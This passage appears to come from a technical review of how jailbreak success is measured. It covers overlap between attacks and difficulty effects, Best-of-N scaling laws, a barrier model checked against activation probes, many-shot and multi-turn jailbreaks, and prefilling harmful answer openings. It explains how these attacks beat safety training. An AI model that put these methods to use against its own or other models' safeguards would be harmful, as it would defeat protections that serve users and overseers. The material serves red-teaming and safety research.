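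Of the 15 pairs without the guard model, five exceeded the null, by at most 0.026. The three estimates of the null differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair from the null. Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of 0.01 to 0.11. The attack got past the guard model only 3% of the time, which limits how high φ can be for these pairs.

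The null would also prevent a mistake in the example above. Running attack A twice gives a φ of 0.64, exactly the same as running A and B. But a pair that only matches the null may still share a mechanism. If separate runs are independent once the request is fixed, then

$$\varphi_{AB} \le \sqrt{\varphi_{AA}\,\varphi_{BB}}$$

where $\varphi_{AA}$ is the expected correlation between two runs of A. Apart from sampling error, two attacks can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. Two attacks that work in exactly the same way would therefore match the null, as would two attacks that have only request difficulty in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed accordingly do not conclude that the safeguards are independent, only that their experiment cannot attribute the overlap to particular pairs of mechanisms.

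### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated the effect of difficulty directly, with a random-intercept model:

$$\log\frac{P_{di}}{1-P_{di}} = \alpha_d + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $P_{di}$ is the probability that the attack gets a harmful answer to request $i$ past safeguard $d$, $\alpha_d$ describes how easily the attack gets past that safeguard, and $u_i$ describes how easy the request is, whichever safeguard is present. The estimated standard deviation of $u_i$, $\sigma$, was 2.73. An attack that succeeds half the time on an average request therefore succeeds about 94% of the time on a request one standard deviation easier and about 6% on a request one standard deviation harder.

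The share of the variance that comes from the request is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3} = \frac{7.45}{7.45+3.29} \approx 0.69$$

where $\pi^2/3$ is the variance this kind of model assigns to chance in each attempt. So 69% of the variance in success, on the model's log-odds scale, came from which request the attacker sent.

Next, the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against Vicuna alone. The average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty explained more of the correlation in the random-intercept model, which predicted a φ of 0.487 from difficulty alone, or 83% of the observed value. The remaining correlation is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because three runs give only a rough measure of a request's difficulty, so the adjustment removes too little of its effect.

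These percentages depend on the model and the requests. With Llama-2 7B in place of Vicuna, adjusting for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar statistical model and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants, so differences between prompts account for about half of the variance that its other predictors left unexplained. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested attacks that use images and found standard deviations between prompts of only 0.76 and 0.64 in two experiments, which correspond to 15% and 11% of the variance by the formula above. A tester therefore can't reuse the 69% from Alotaibi and Ahmed and has to estimate difficulty again for each set of attacks.

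### Noise from the judge and from the model

The judge can also change the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that when they gave their judge the same reply twice, it changed its verdict about whether the attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases. They therefore took the majority of five verdicts. Two such majorities on identical replies correlated at 0.926 on average, so most of the disagreement between repeated attacks came from the attacks rather than the judge.

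The judge also declined to assess 240 of 8,003 replies, most of them from successful attacks. Counting these as failures would have raised the null from 0.620 to 0.685, but the researchers had a second judge assess them instead. One author also labelled 618 replies, mainly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. With these human labels, the null was 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it, so the conclusion still holds. However, the labels came from only one person, who agreed with the judge on 79% of a sample of cases where its five verdicts were unanimous.

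The model's replies varied too, even though the researchers had set it to always choose the most probable token. When they sent identical prompts again, 6.3% of the replies were different. A computer that processes several prompts together can round numbers slightly differently depending on how the prompts are grouped, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. A tester therefore can't assume that the attack or a safeguard caused a change in the reply.

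The result on Vicuna also held for another type of attack, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply. The null was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. On Llama-2 the comparison failed because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, too few to estimate the null reliably. Three runs gave estimates of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Only the first was available after two runs, and no pair exceeded it, so the result looked clear until the third run. Both models are small and old, and the study used only one set of requests.

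### Testing two attacks on one model

Applying this method to pairs of attacks on one model extends Alotaibi and Ahmed's work and introduces a new problem. Their safeguards were separate components, so they could remove them and measure how readily the model answered each request without them. An outsider can't remove a model's refusal mechanism, and a request may be easy because it barely activates a gate that every attack has to get past. Adjusting for difficulty would then also remove the evidence for that gate. The test can therefore detect only what two attacks share beyond what attacks in general share.

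A sound test would run both attacks, and several others, on the same requests, with the same model, judge and settings. The prompts would still differ, since each attack alters the request in its own way. The tester should also send the plain requests to see whether the attacks change the results, because two alterations that have no effect on a model would appear to agree very well. Similarly, in the comparison on identical prompts, two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards had a φ of 1.000 only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both gave the same results as Vicuna alone.

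Recording which model answered each prompt, where the service reveals this, also helps testers confirm that they compared both attacks on the same model. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and got another in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change.

Each attack needs at least three independent runs to estimate $\varphi_{AA}$ and $\varphi_{BB}$, the correlations between runs of the same attack. These determine the highest φ that the pair could be expected to reach. If an attack succeeds on largely different requests in each run, its successes are mostly luck, and its correlation with another attack will be low even if the two share a mechanism.

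The tester then estimates each request's difficulty from attacks other than the two being compared. Success on plain requests is a poor substitute because it is often too rare to measure and, as Maple and colleagues found, can vary much more between subjects than success under attack does. The choice of other attacks also affects the estimate. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 54% of the overlap between AI judges when two other judges were used to measure difficulty, but 32% after adding a rule-based filter. With a stricter definition of a miss, the figures were 62% and 48%. Yang concludes that the data do not determine the share, so a tester should report several estimates.

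The final step is to calculate the φ that difficulty alone would produce, which is the null for a pair of attacks, and subtract it from the observed φ. The difference, called the excess, has to be large compared with its variation between runs, which requires many requests. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight attacks has a suitable design, but it used only 50 requests, so the 95% interval around a φ near zero extends roughly 0.28 in each direction.

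### What an excess would mean

Suppose the easy requests in the earlier example are half about fraud and half about weapons, and attacks in general succeed equally often on the two subjects. But attacks A and B each succeed on 90% of the fraud requests and 50% of the weapons requests, so each succeeds on 70% of the easy requests. If their successes were unrelated, both would succeed on 49% of the easy requests, but both actually succeed on (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 53%. This gives a φ of 0.19 among requests of equal difficulty.

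An excess like this would show that A and B are sensitive to the same difference between requests, and that most other attacks are not. A and B might both have to get past a gate for weapons that other attacks avoid. But they might instead both demand an answer format in which the model writes badly about weapons, or elicit a style of reply that the judge misreads. Nguyen and colleagues found that judges' ratings of answer quality shifted by different amounts when the same answers were given a sad, cheerful, angry or fearful tone, so two attacks that produce a similar tone could share the judge's mistakes. Yang warns against treating overlap that difficulty doesn't explain as evidence of a shared mechanism. The excess may only mean that difficulty has more than one dimension, and checking this requires a separate test for more than one hidden variable. The excess would still help a researcher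 with white-box access decide which attacks to compare first.

### What a correlation near zero would mean

Attacks that work in the same way can have almost uncorrelated successes if luck plays a large part in them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested three versions of an attack in which one language model writes prompts for another. On the first round against a Mistral model, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. They take the gap between the best version's 24% and the combined 48% as a sign that the versions complement one another. If the versions had succeeded independently, the combined figure would have been 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%, so they had little or no overall tendency to succeed on the same requests. But the versions differ only in the kind of persuasion they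 use, and three runs of a single version might have covered just as many requests. By the third round, at least one version had succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with the 93% expected if they were independent, which suggests more overlap than chance would produce.

A low correlation can also result from opposing effects. When difficulty differs between attacks, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative:

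$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

If role-play worked best on requests that fit naturally into a story, and encoding worked best on short technical ones, the two attacks would tend to succeed on different requests. If both also had to get past one shared gate, that would increase the overlap between their successes, and the two effects could cancel out.

In Yang's main data, the rule-based filter and the AI judges had a median φ of only 0.014 under the stricter definition of a miss. Yang tested this result and found that it was not good enough evidence of independence. One test counted any φ reliably below 0.30 as negligible, but a pair of judges whose errors were clearly related also passed it. On a set of actions from another research team, the filter and the judges missed the same actions much more often than independence would predict, and much of this overlap came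 from the difficulty of the actions. The low correlation was therefore partly a feature of the original data.

A correlation near zero between two attacks is most informative when the results of repeated runs of each attack correlate strongly. If $\varphi_{AA}$ and $\varphi_{BB}$ are both 0.6 and $\varphi_{AB}$ is close to zero, each attack tends to succeed on the same requests when repeated, but its successes don't predict the other's. That is strong evidence against a shared gate whose signal each attack lowers by a fixed amount. A single gate is still possible, because each attack may lower the signal more for some requests than for others.

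## How success grows with repeated attempts and added examples

A tester who sends each request once learns the average success rate but not how the chance of success varies between requests. Repeated attempts can reveal that variation. Suppose a request has a fixed probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $N$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a set of $K$ requests with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_K$, the expected share that gets at least one harmful answer is

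$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

Two hypothetical sets of requests have the same average single-attempt success rate of 5.05%. In the uniform set, every request has $p = 0.0505$. In the mixed set, half the requests have $p = 0.1$ and the other half have $p = 0.001$.

| Attempts per request | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
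| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests in the mixed set have succeeded, but only about 10% of the hard ones have. Repeating a request that has already succeeded doesn't raise the success rate. So for a given average single-attempt rate, variation between requests always lowers the success rate after several attempts.

A tester who knew $\text{ASR}_N$ exactly for every $N$ could work out the whole distribution of $p$ across the requests, but nothing more, because two models with the same distribution of $p$ have the same curve even if they compute refusals differently.

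*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two safeguards for Gemma-2-9B on 100 requests, with 100 attempts per request. One stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed at least once on 12 requests. The other stopped 95.6%, letting through about twenty times as many attempts, yet it failed at least once on only 10 requests.

The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. If the prompt stays the same and the model always picks the most probable token, 100 attempts are little better than one. The attacks below avoid this by randomly altering the prompt, randomly sampling the model's reply, or both.

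### A power law and where it comes from

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues sent 159 harmful requests to each model up to 10,000 times, with new random changes to the text on every attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. For many models, the results fitted the formula

$$-\log(\text{ASR}_N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

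When success is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer. Every tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by about the same factor, which is 2 if $b$ is 0.3. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The exponent $b$ was similar for many models, but $a$ varied widely.

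Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, that the power law appears only when results are averaged over requests. A common exponent therefore does not necessarily mean that the models share a safety mechanism. For a single request, the failure probability falls exponentially with $N$, much faster than any power law, and the data from Hughes and colleagues confirmed this.

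Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law if and only if, under mild conditions, the density of $p$ across requests is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. With $C$ as the constant of proportionality, the surviving share for large $N$ is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is a constant for a given $b$. As the attempts add up, the easier requests drop out and the remaining ones are harder and harder, which slows the average down. The power law describes how many very hard requests the set contains.

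This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues found. For Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

The same power law appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where refusal is not involved, so finding it in jailbreak data is not evidence for any particular safety mechanism. The exponents may be similar across models partly because Hughes and colleagues tested all the models on the same requests.

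### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family with density proportional to $p^{b-1}(1-p)^{d-1}$. The surviving share is then approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(b+d)}{\Gamma(d)}\,N^{-b}$$

A larger $b$ means fewer very hard requests and faster growth in success. Feng and colleagues estimated the distribution from 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

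A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true $p$, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this method estimates $p = 0$ and predicts that it will never succeed. But its true $p$ could easily be 0.005, which would give it a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on a single attempt than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. The suffix attack's successes must have been more concentrated on particular requests. A tester who compared only single attempts would miss this difference in concentration,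 which is a better clue to how the attacks work than their ranking.

However, the clue is specific to the combination of attack, model, judge and requests. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters describe the chosen requests under the chosen procedure, and may change if either does. One model could have a larger $b$ than another because its safety training left fewer requests strongly protected, or because the tester happened to choose fewer difficult requests.

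### Does the curve become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. Without an attack, or with a weak one, the surviving share followed a power law. When they added optimised adversarial text to the prompts of weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, it fell approximately as

$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

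The exponential factor $e^{-\mu N}$ eventually dominates. For a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

Halder and colleagues explain the change by looking at the safest requests. If some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest requests have some minimum chance of a harmful answer, $\mu$ is positive. With a minimum of 1%, the share of requests that have produced no harmful answer after 1,000 attempts can't exceed $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

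This would be useful evidence about a model's internals. An attack that gives every request a minimum chance of success might weaken something that all refusals depend on, such as a shared gate. If an attack still rarely works on some requests, it might be getting past only some of the model's protections. Halder and colleagues do not test this with activations, but they illustrate their explanation with a mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which an attack makes unsafe groups of replies more probable.

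Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a less interesting explanation for a crossover to exponential decay, which is that the set of requests is finite. If each of $K$ requests can succeed, the hardest has some per-attempt success probability $p_{\min}$ above zero. After enough attempts, it is almost the only one left, and the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after $N$ attempts is approximately $(1-p_{\min})^N / K$. This share decays exponentially even if the attack imposes no minimum success probability on requests in general.

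Biroli found this pattern on Qwen2.5-3B with 400 requests. When Biroli repeated the calculation on smaller random subsets, the curve became exponential earlier. A larger set is likely to contain harder requests, so the crossover comes later. If an attack gave every possible request a minimum chance of success, adding requests would not keep postponing the crossover, so adding requests is a way to test the two explanations.

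The judge's errors can also create a minimum. In Biroli's main data, the crossover came after about 100 attempts, largely because the judge wrongly marked many replies to the hardest requests as unsafe. A person checked 97 replies to the 20 hardest requests, all marked as unsafe by this judge alone, and found only two of them harmful. With a stricter judge, some of the hardest requests had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, and the crossover estimated from Biroli's model was around 20,000.

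Halder and colleagues reported the crossover for optimised adversarial text, which Biroli did not test, so it remains unclear which explanation applies to their results. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead describes success as an exponential curve that levels off as the attacker uses more computation. Over a limited range of attempts, curves from several of these families can look similar.

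### Biroli's five parameters

Biroli tried to derive the curve from a mechanism inside the model, which is the most direct attempt so far to infer a model's internals from attack statistics. The derivation relies on separating two kinds of repetition. A tester can make a new random alteration of a request, which varies the input, or ask the model for another reply to the same altered prompt, which varies only the model's random choices.

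In the model, request $i$ with alteration $a$ gets an unsafe reply with probability

$$p_{ia} = e^{-\alpha_i}\, e^{-\eta_{ia}/T}$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $\alpha_i$ is a barrier that depends only on the request, and $\eta_{ia}$ is an additional barrier that depends on the alteration. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it rises. The additional barriers for a request follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta_i$, so a request with a large $\beta_i$ has mostly low ones. Biroli's picture comes from physics: a reply starts in a safe region, like a particle in a trap, and random movement occasionally carries it through a narrow passage and over a barrier into an unsafe region.

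Five numbers describe how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary between requests. Biroli estimated them for three families of open-weight models and found large differences between Llama and Gemma.

| Parameter | Suggested meaning | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $\alpha$ | Basic protection, whatever the alteration | 0.47 | 2.68 |
| Spread of $\alpha$ | Variation in basic protection between requests | 0.72 | 0.63 |
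| Mean of $\log\beta$ | Susceptibility to alterations | −1.97 | 0.91 |
| Spread of $\log\beta$ | Variation in susceptibility between requests | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of $\alpha$ and $\log\beta$ | Whether well-protected requests are also more susceptible | −0.52 | −0.46 |

On Biroli's interpretation, Gemma relies mainly on a barrier that alterations don't affect, and Llama relies almost entirely on barriers that vary between alterations. To illustrate this, we can put the mean values of $\alpha$ and $\log\beta$ into the formula, with $T = 1$.

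| For a request with average parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over all alterations | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Highest success rate any alteration can have | 62% | 6.9% |
| Success rate on a second try with an alteration that worked once | 33% | 5.3% |

The average success rates are fairly close, but in Llama success depends heavily on the particular alteration, while in Gemma all alterations have a similar and fairly low chance of success. To see this difference, a tester has to repeat individual prompts as well as try many different alterations.

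Hughes and colleagues made a similar measurement with black-box access. They took altered prompts that had already worked, sent them again, and got harmful answers about 20% of the time, so even a successful jailbreak usually fails when repeated. If the alterations made no difference, these prompts would succeed no more often than other versions of the same request. For requests that rarely succeed, the 20% rate therefore suggests that some alterations matter a lot.

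### How well the model predicts

To test the model, Biroli estimated its parameters from at most 100 alterations per request for two Qwen language models, then predicted the surviving share for up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both language models. The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9, and a simple power law was less accurate than either distribution for both.

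The power law did worse because its exponent is constant, while the measured exponent kept rising with more attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, a range in which no single request dominated the result. Biroli's model predicts such a rise because it makes very hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. Comparing exponents between models therefore requires care, because they depend on the number of attempts over which they are measured.

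With the stricter labels, parameters fitted to half the requests also predicted the surviving share of the other half to within a factor of about 1.2. In a second test, Biroli used results at one temperature to predict success at four others. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of predictions that assumed temperature affects both barriers. This is the best behavioural evidence for treating the two barriers differently, although it comes from one model and 100 requests.

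However, the proposed mechanism could predict the results well and still be wrong. It implies that success probabilities across requests are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors also produces this distribution, so a language model with several gates, each with its own chance of failing, could produce it too. The temperature result is also ambiguous, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely in any language model, including opening tokens that lead to compliance.

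The data give only weak evidence on whether different subjects have separate gates. In a test on 200 requests from another benchmark, the average barrier differed between six categories of harm, but about three quarters of the variance lay within categories. With stricter judging, the differences between categories were no longer statistically significant.

### What the activations confirm

Biroli looked for parts of the model in activations, mainly those of Qwen2.5-3B. The clearest success was with the barrier that depends on the alteration. If this barrier exists, an activation at the end of the altered prompt should already contain information about how likely the alteration is to work. Biroli trained a linear probe to predict this likelihood relative to other alterations of the same request. On new requests, the probe explained 69% of the variance in log success rates.

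The probe could predict nothing from the vectors that enter the first layer, and it did best at 80% to 95% of the model's depth. The model must therefore compute the relevant information before a linear probe can read it. The results fit the view that much of the variation between alterations is settled before the reply begins, though random sampling still determines the outcome of each attempt.

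Biroli then tested whether this signal affects the model's behaviour. Adding a vector along the probe's direction to the prompt's activations raised the unsafe rate from 6.1% to 15.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 2.5%. A random vector of the same size had little effect. But these vectors were about half as long as the activation, and alterations naturally cause smaller changes. Biroli estimated that a change of that smaller size would have about one-thirtieth of the effect implied by the probe's predictions. The direction therefore tracks an alteration's effect but is not the main way the alteration produces it.

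Another experiment adjusted the alteration instead of the activation. A small adjustment that raised the probe's reading by about one standard deviation increased the unsafe rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and one that lowered the reading reduced the rate to 2.2%. With random adjustments twice as large, the rate was 5.9%. This is good causal evidence that the alterations change something the probe detects and that this change affects refusal, at least for the 30 requests tested.

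The activation evidence for the rest of the model is weaker. Biroli found a direction that separates safe replies from unsafe ones, but refusals and compliant replies contain different words, so such a direction would exist under almost any mechanism. Biroli assumes a single boundary between safe and unsafe text, partly because of work by Arditi and colleagues, and does not test whether several boundaries would fit better. No activation measurement isolates $\alpha$ as a separate component, and the trap with its narrow passage is still an analogy that fits the numbers.

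### The contrast between Llama and Gemma

The probe results offer some support for the claimed difference between Llama and Gemma. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.76 for Llama but only 0.19 for Gemma, as we would expect if alterations matter much less in Gemma. Part of the gap comes from noise, since Biroli collected only 32 replies per altered prompt from these two models. After allowing for this noise, the probe captured 81% of the predictable variance in Llama but only 43% in Gemma.

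The strength of the alterations is a more serious problem. In most of the experiments, Biroli left the prompt's text unchanged and added random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, which requires white-box access. Biroli chose a different amount of noise for each model so that typical success rates would be between 1% and 5%, and the fitted parameters depend on that choice. In Qwen2.5-3B, varying the noise moved the mean of $\alpha$ from 5.00 to 1.40, a larger change than the gap between Llama and Gemma. The mean of $\log\beta$ changed much less, so the noise level is less likely to explain the models' difference in susceptibility.

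Biroli repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with random changes to the letters of the prompt, which anyone with black-box access can make. The general form of the statistical model also fitted these results, but its five parameters differed even from those for noise of similar strength. Biroli therefore describes the parameters as a measure of how a model resists a given type of alteration. Biroli did not compare Llama and Gemma under letter changes, so an outsider might not find the same contrast between them.

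The parameters also depend on the judge. On the same Qwen2.5-3B replies, the main judge marked 4.4% as unsafe and the stricter one 0.3%. Switching judges raised the mean of $\alpha$ from 1.81 to 4.70, again more than the gap between Llama and Gemma. In a manual check, only 14% of the replies the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter judge flagged. Biroli used the stricter judge only for the Qwen models, so the comparison between Llama and Gemma relies on the less accurate judge.

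There is better evidence that training creates the barriers. Biroli compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using the same noise and judge. The base model gave an unsafe reply to a typical altered request about half the time, while the chat model had much higher barriers of both kinds. Biroli also notes that Llama and Gemma had different kinds of safety training, but leaves open whether this explains their different parameters.

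### Adding examples to the prompt

An attacker can also make a single attempt stronger by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They measured how the probability of a harmful answer changed with the number of examples $n$ and found another power law:

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

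On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line, where $c$ sets the intercept and $k$ sets the slope. Safety training raised the intercept, so prompts with few examples became less likely to work. But it barely changed the slope, so doubling the number of examples still had nearly the same proportional effect.

If $k$ is 0.5 and safety training doubles $c$, the attack needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Such training only delays the jailbreak if the model accepts prompts long enough to hold the extra examples.

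Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. This suggested that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, and that safety training had changed the model's starting point but not how it learns from context. This is plausible and would explain why the weakness is hard to remove without making the model less useful. But the evidence is based on probabilities, which require grey-box access to measure, and an unchanged power-law slope does not identify which components do the learning.

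Hughes and colleagues also found similar slopes and different intercepts, but their slope, measured over repeated attempts, depends on how success probabilities vary between requests. It can take any value even if the model doesn't change during the test. With added examples, the model reads a different prompt at each point on the curve, so the slope can be evidence of how the model responds to context. Even then, an average over many requests may have a different slope from the individual requests, so a researcher would need to check each request's curve.

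### Conversations compared with retries

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads an attack over several messages in one conversation. These attacks often have higher success rates than single prompts. This might be because the model's refusal weakens as the conversation develops, or because each message gives the attacker another chance to succeed. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) concludes that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn attacks several times, after accounting for what an attacker can learn from refusals.

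It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether a multi-turn attack works by steering the conversation or just by making more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the gap to gradual steering. But if every request had a 35% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed $1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$ of the time, slightly more often than the five-turn attack.

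That figure is the most that retries could achieve. If 35% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, five attempts would still succeed only 35% of the time. Retrying real requests would give a rate somewhere in between, so the conversation may well have added something. Working out how much would again require knowing how success rates vary between requests, which the two averages don't show.

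*MultiBreak* compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts with one attempt each. The multi-turn prompts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8 percentage points. Part of that increase may be chance, because categories chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when tested again.

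The comparison also favours the multi-turn prompts in other ways. Different language models wrote the two kinds of prompt, and the benchmark kept multi-turn prompts that had already succeeded against several models. A multi-turn attempt also uses up to six messages, while a single-turn attempt uses one. These results are good evidence that the benchmark's multi-turn prompts are effective, but they don't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of selection and extra messages.

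The benchmark's multi-turn prompts worked on GPT-4.1-mini 74.8% of the time on the first attempt and 88.4% within ten attempts, according to one judge. If all the prompts had been equally effective, ten attempts would have raised the success rate to almost exactly 100%. Some of the prompts therefore hardly ever work on this model, and repeating them helps little.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success of multi-turn attacks depends on the number of tries. They ran five published attacks with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model, then repeated them with no restarts and at most three retries per turn and ten exchanges. On GPT-5, the success rates of three attacks fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, from 56.6% to 31.8% and from 35.2% to 15.1%. The fourth attack's rate fell only from 71.1% to 65.4%, and the rate of the fifth, which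 escalates a conversation gradually, stayed at about 24%.

Much of the original success of the three attacks that lost the most evidently came from extra search. The stable results are harder to attribute to retries, though some came from lenient judging. The rate of 71.1% with the original settings fell to 12.0% when three judges had to agree. In another experiment, *MT-JailBench* found that repeated random runs of a single strategy eventually did about as well as runs that each used a different strategy. Variety in the conversations mattered, but it did not require planning different strategies.

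None of these *MT-JailBench* experiments includes a single-turn attack with the same number of tries, so we can't use them to determine whether conversation itself weakens refusal. A better test would compare two conditions with the same requests, attacker, judge and number of messages. The attacker would have the same information in both, and only the text given to the target model would differ. In one condition, the model would receive the whole conversation so far. In the other, it would receive only the latest message, which the attacker could rewrite, using the earlier replies, so that it made sense alone.

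If the model gave harmful answers more often when it could see the earlier conversation, the cause would probably be its own previous replies or the accumulated context, and researchers could check whether the harmfulness and refusal signals also changed from turn to turn. If the rate per request were the same with and without the conversation history, researchers would not need to assume that the conversation had weakened the model's defences.

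## What changes when one feature of the prompt or answer is varied

A ranking of attacks compares prompts that differ in many ways. A role-play prompt tends to be longer than an encoded one and to ask for a different style of answer, so either difference could explain a gap between their success rates. A controlled contrast changes one feature and keeps the request, model and judge the same. Wei and colleagues did this when they reversed a set of rules about wording.

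Testing each request both with and without the feature rules out differences in request difficulty as an explanation for the result. Suppose a model answers 10 of 50 requests without the feature and 20 with it, and the 20 include the original 10. Ten requests changed from refusal to answer, and none changed from answer to refusal. If the feature made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the chance of all ten being from refusal to answer would be about 1 in 1,000.

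The result would show that the feature matters, but not which part of the model responds to it, because a single change to a prompt can have several effects inside the model. Translating a request, for example, changes the words, often the script, and how well the model processes it. Researchers have followed up three such contrasts by measuring token probabilities or activations.

### The opening of the answer

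In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues used grey-box access to set the first words of models' replies to 330 harmful requests. They first made base models, which have had no safety training, start their replies like refusals.

| Opening set by the researchers | Harmful replies, Llama-2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
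| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal once someone had started it. The chat version of Llama-2 7B gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, but when its reply began with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

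These results suggested that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of each model as both read the same harmful answers. At each token position $k$, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

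The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. $D_k$ is zero if the models make identical predictions. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave one a probability of 99% while the base model gave it 1%, $D_k$ would be about 4.5. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. By the middle of a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting nearly the same text as a model with no safety training.

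Training gives a model little reason to do more than open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't normally begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise. If the first token of a harmful answer has zero probability, so does the whole answer, even if the model would be certain to produce the rest after that token.

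Qi and colleagues then tried to extend the effect to later tokens. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless examples to keep the model useful. The divergence at later tokens rose, and attacks succeeded less often.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
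| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
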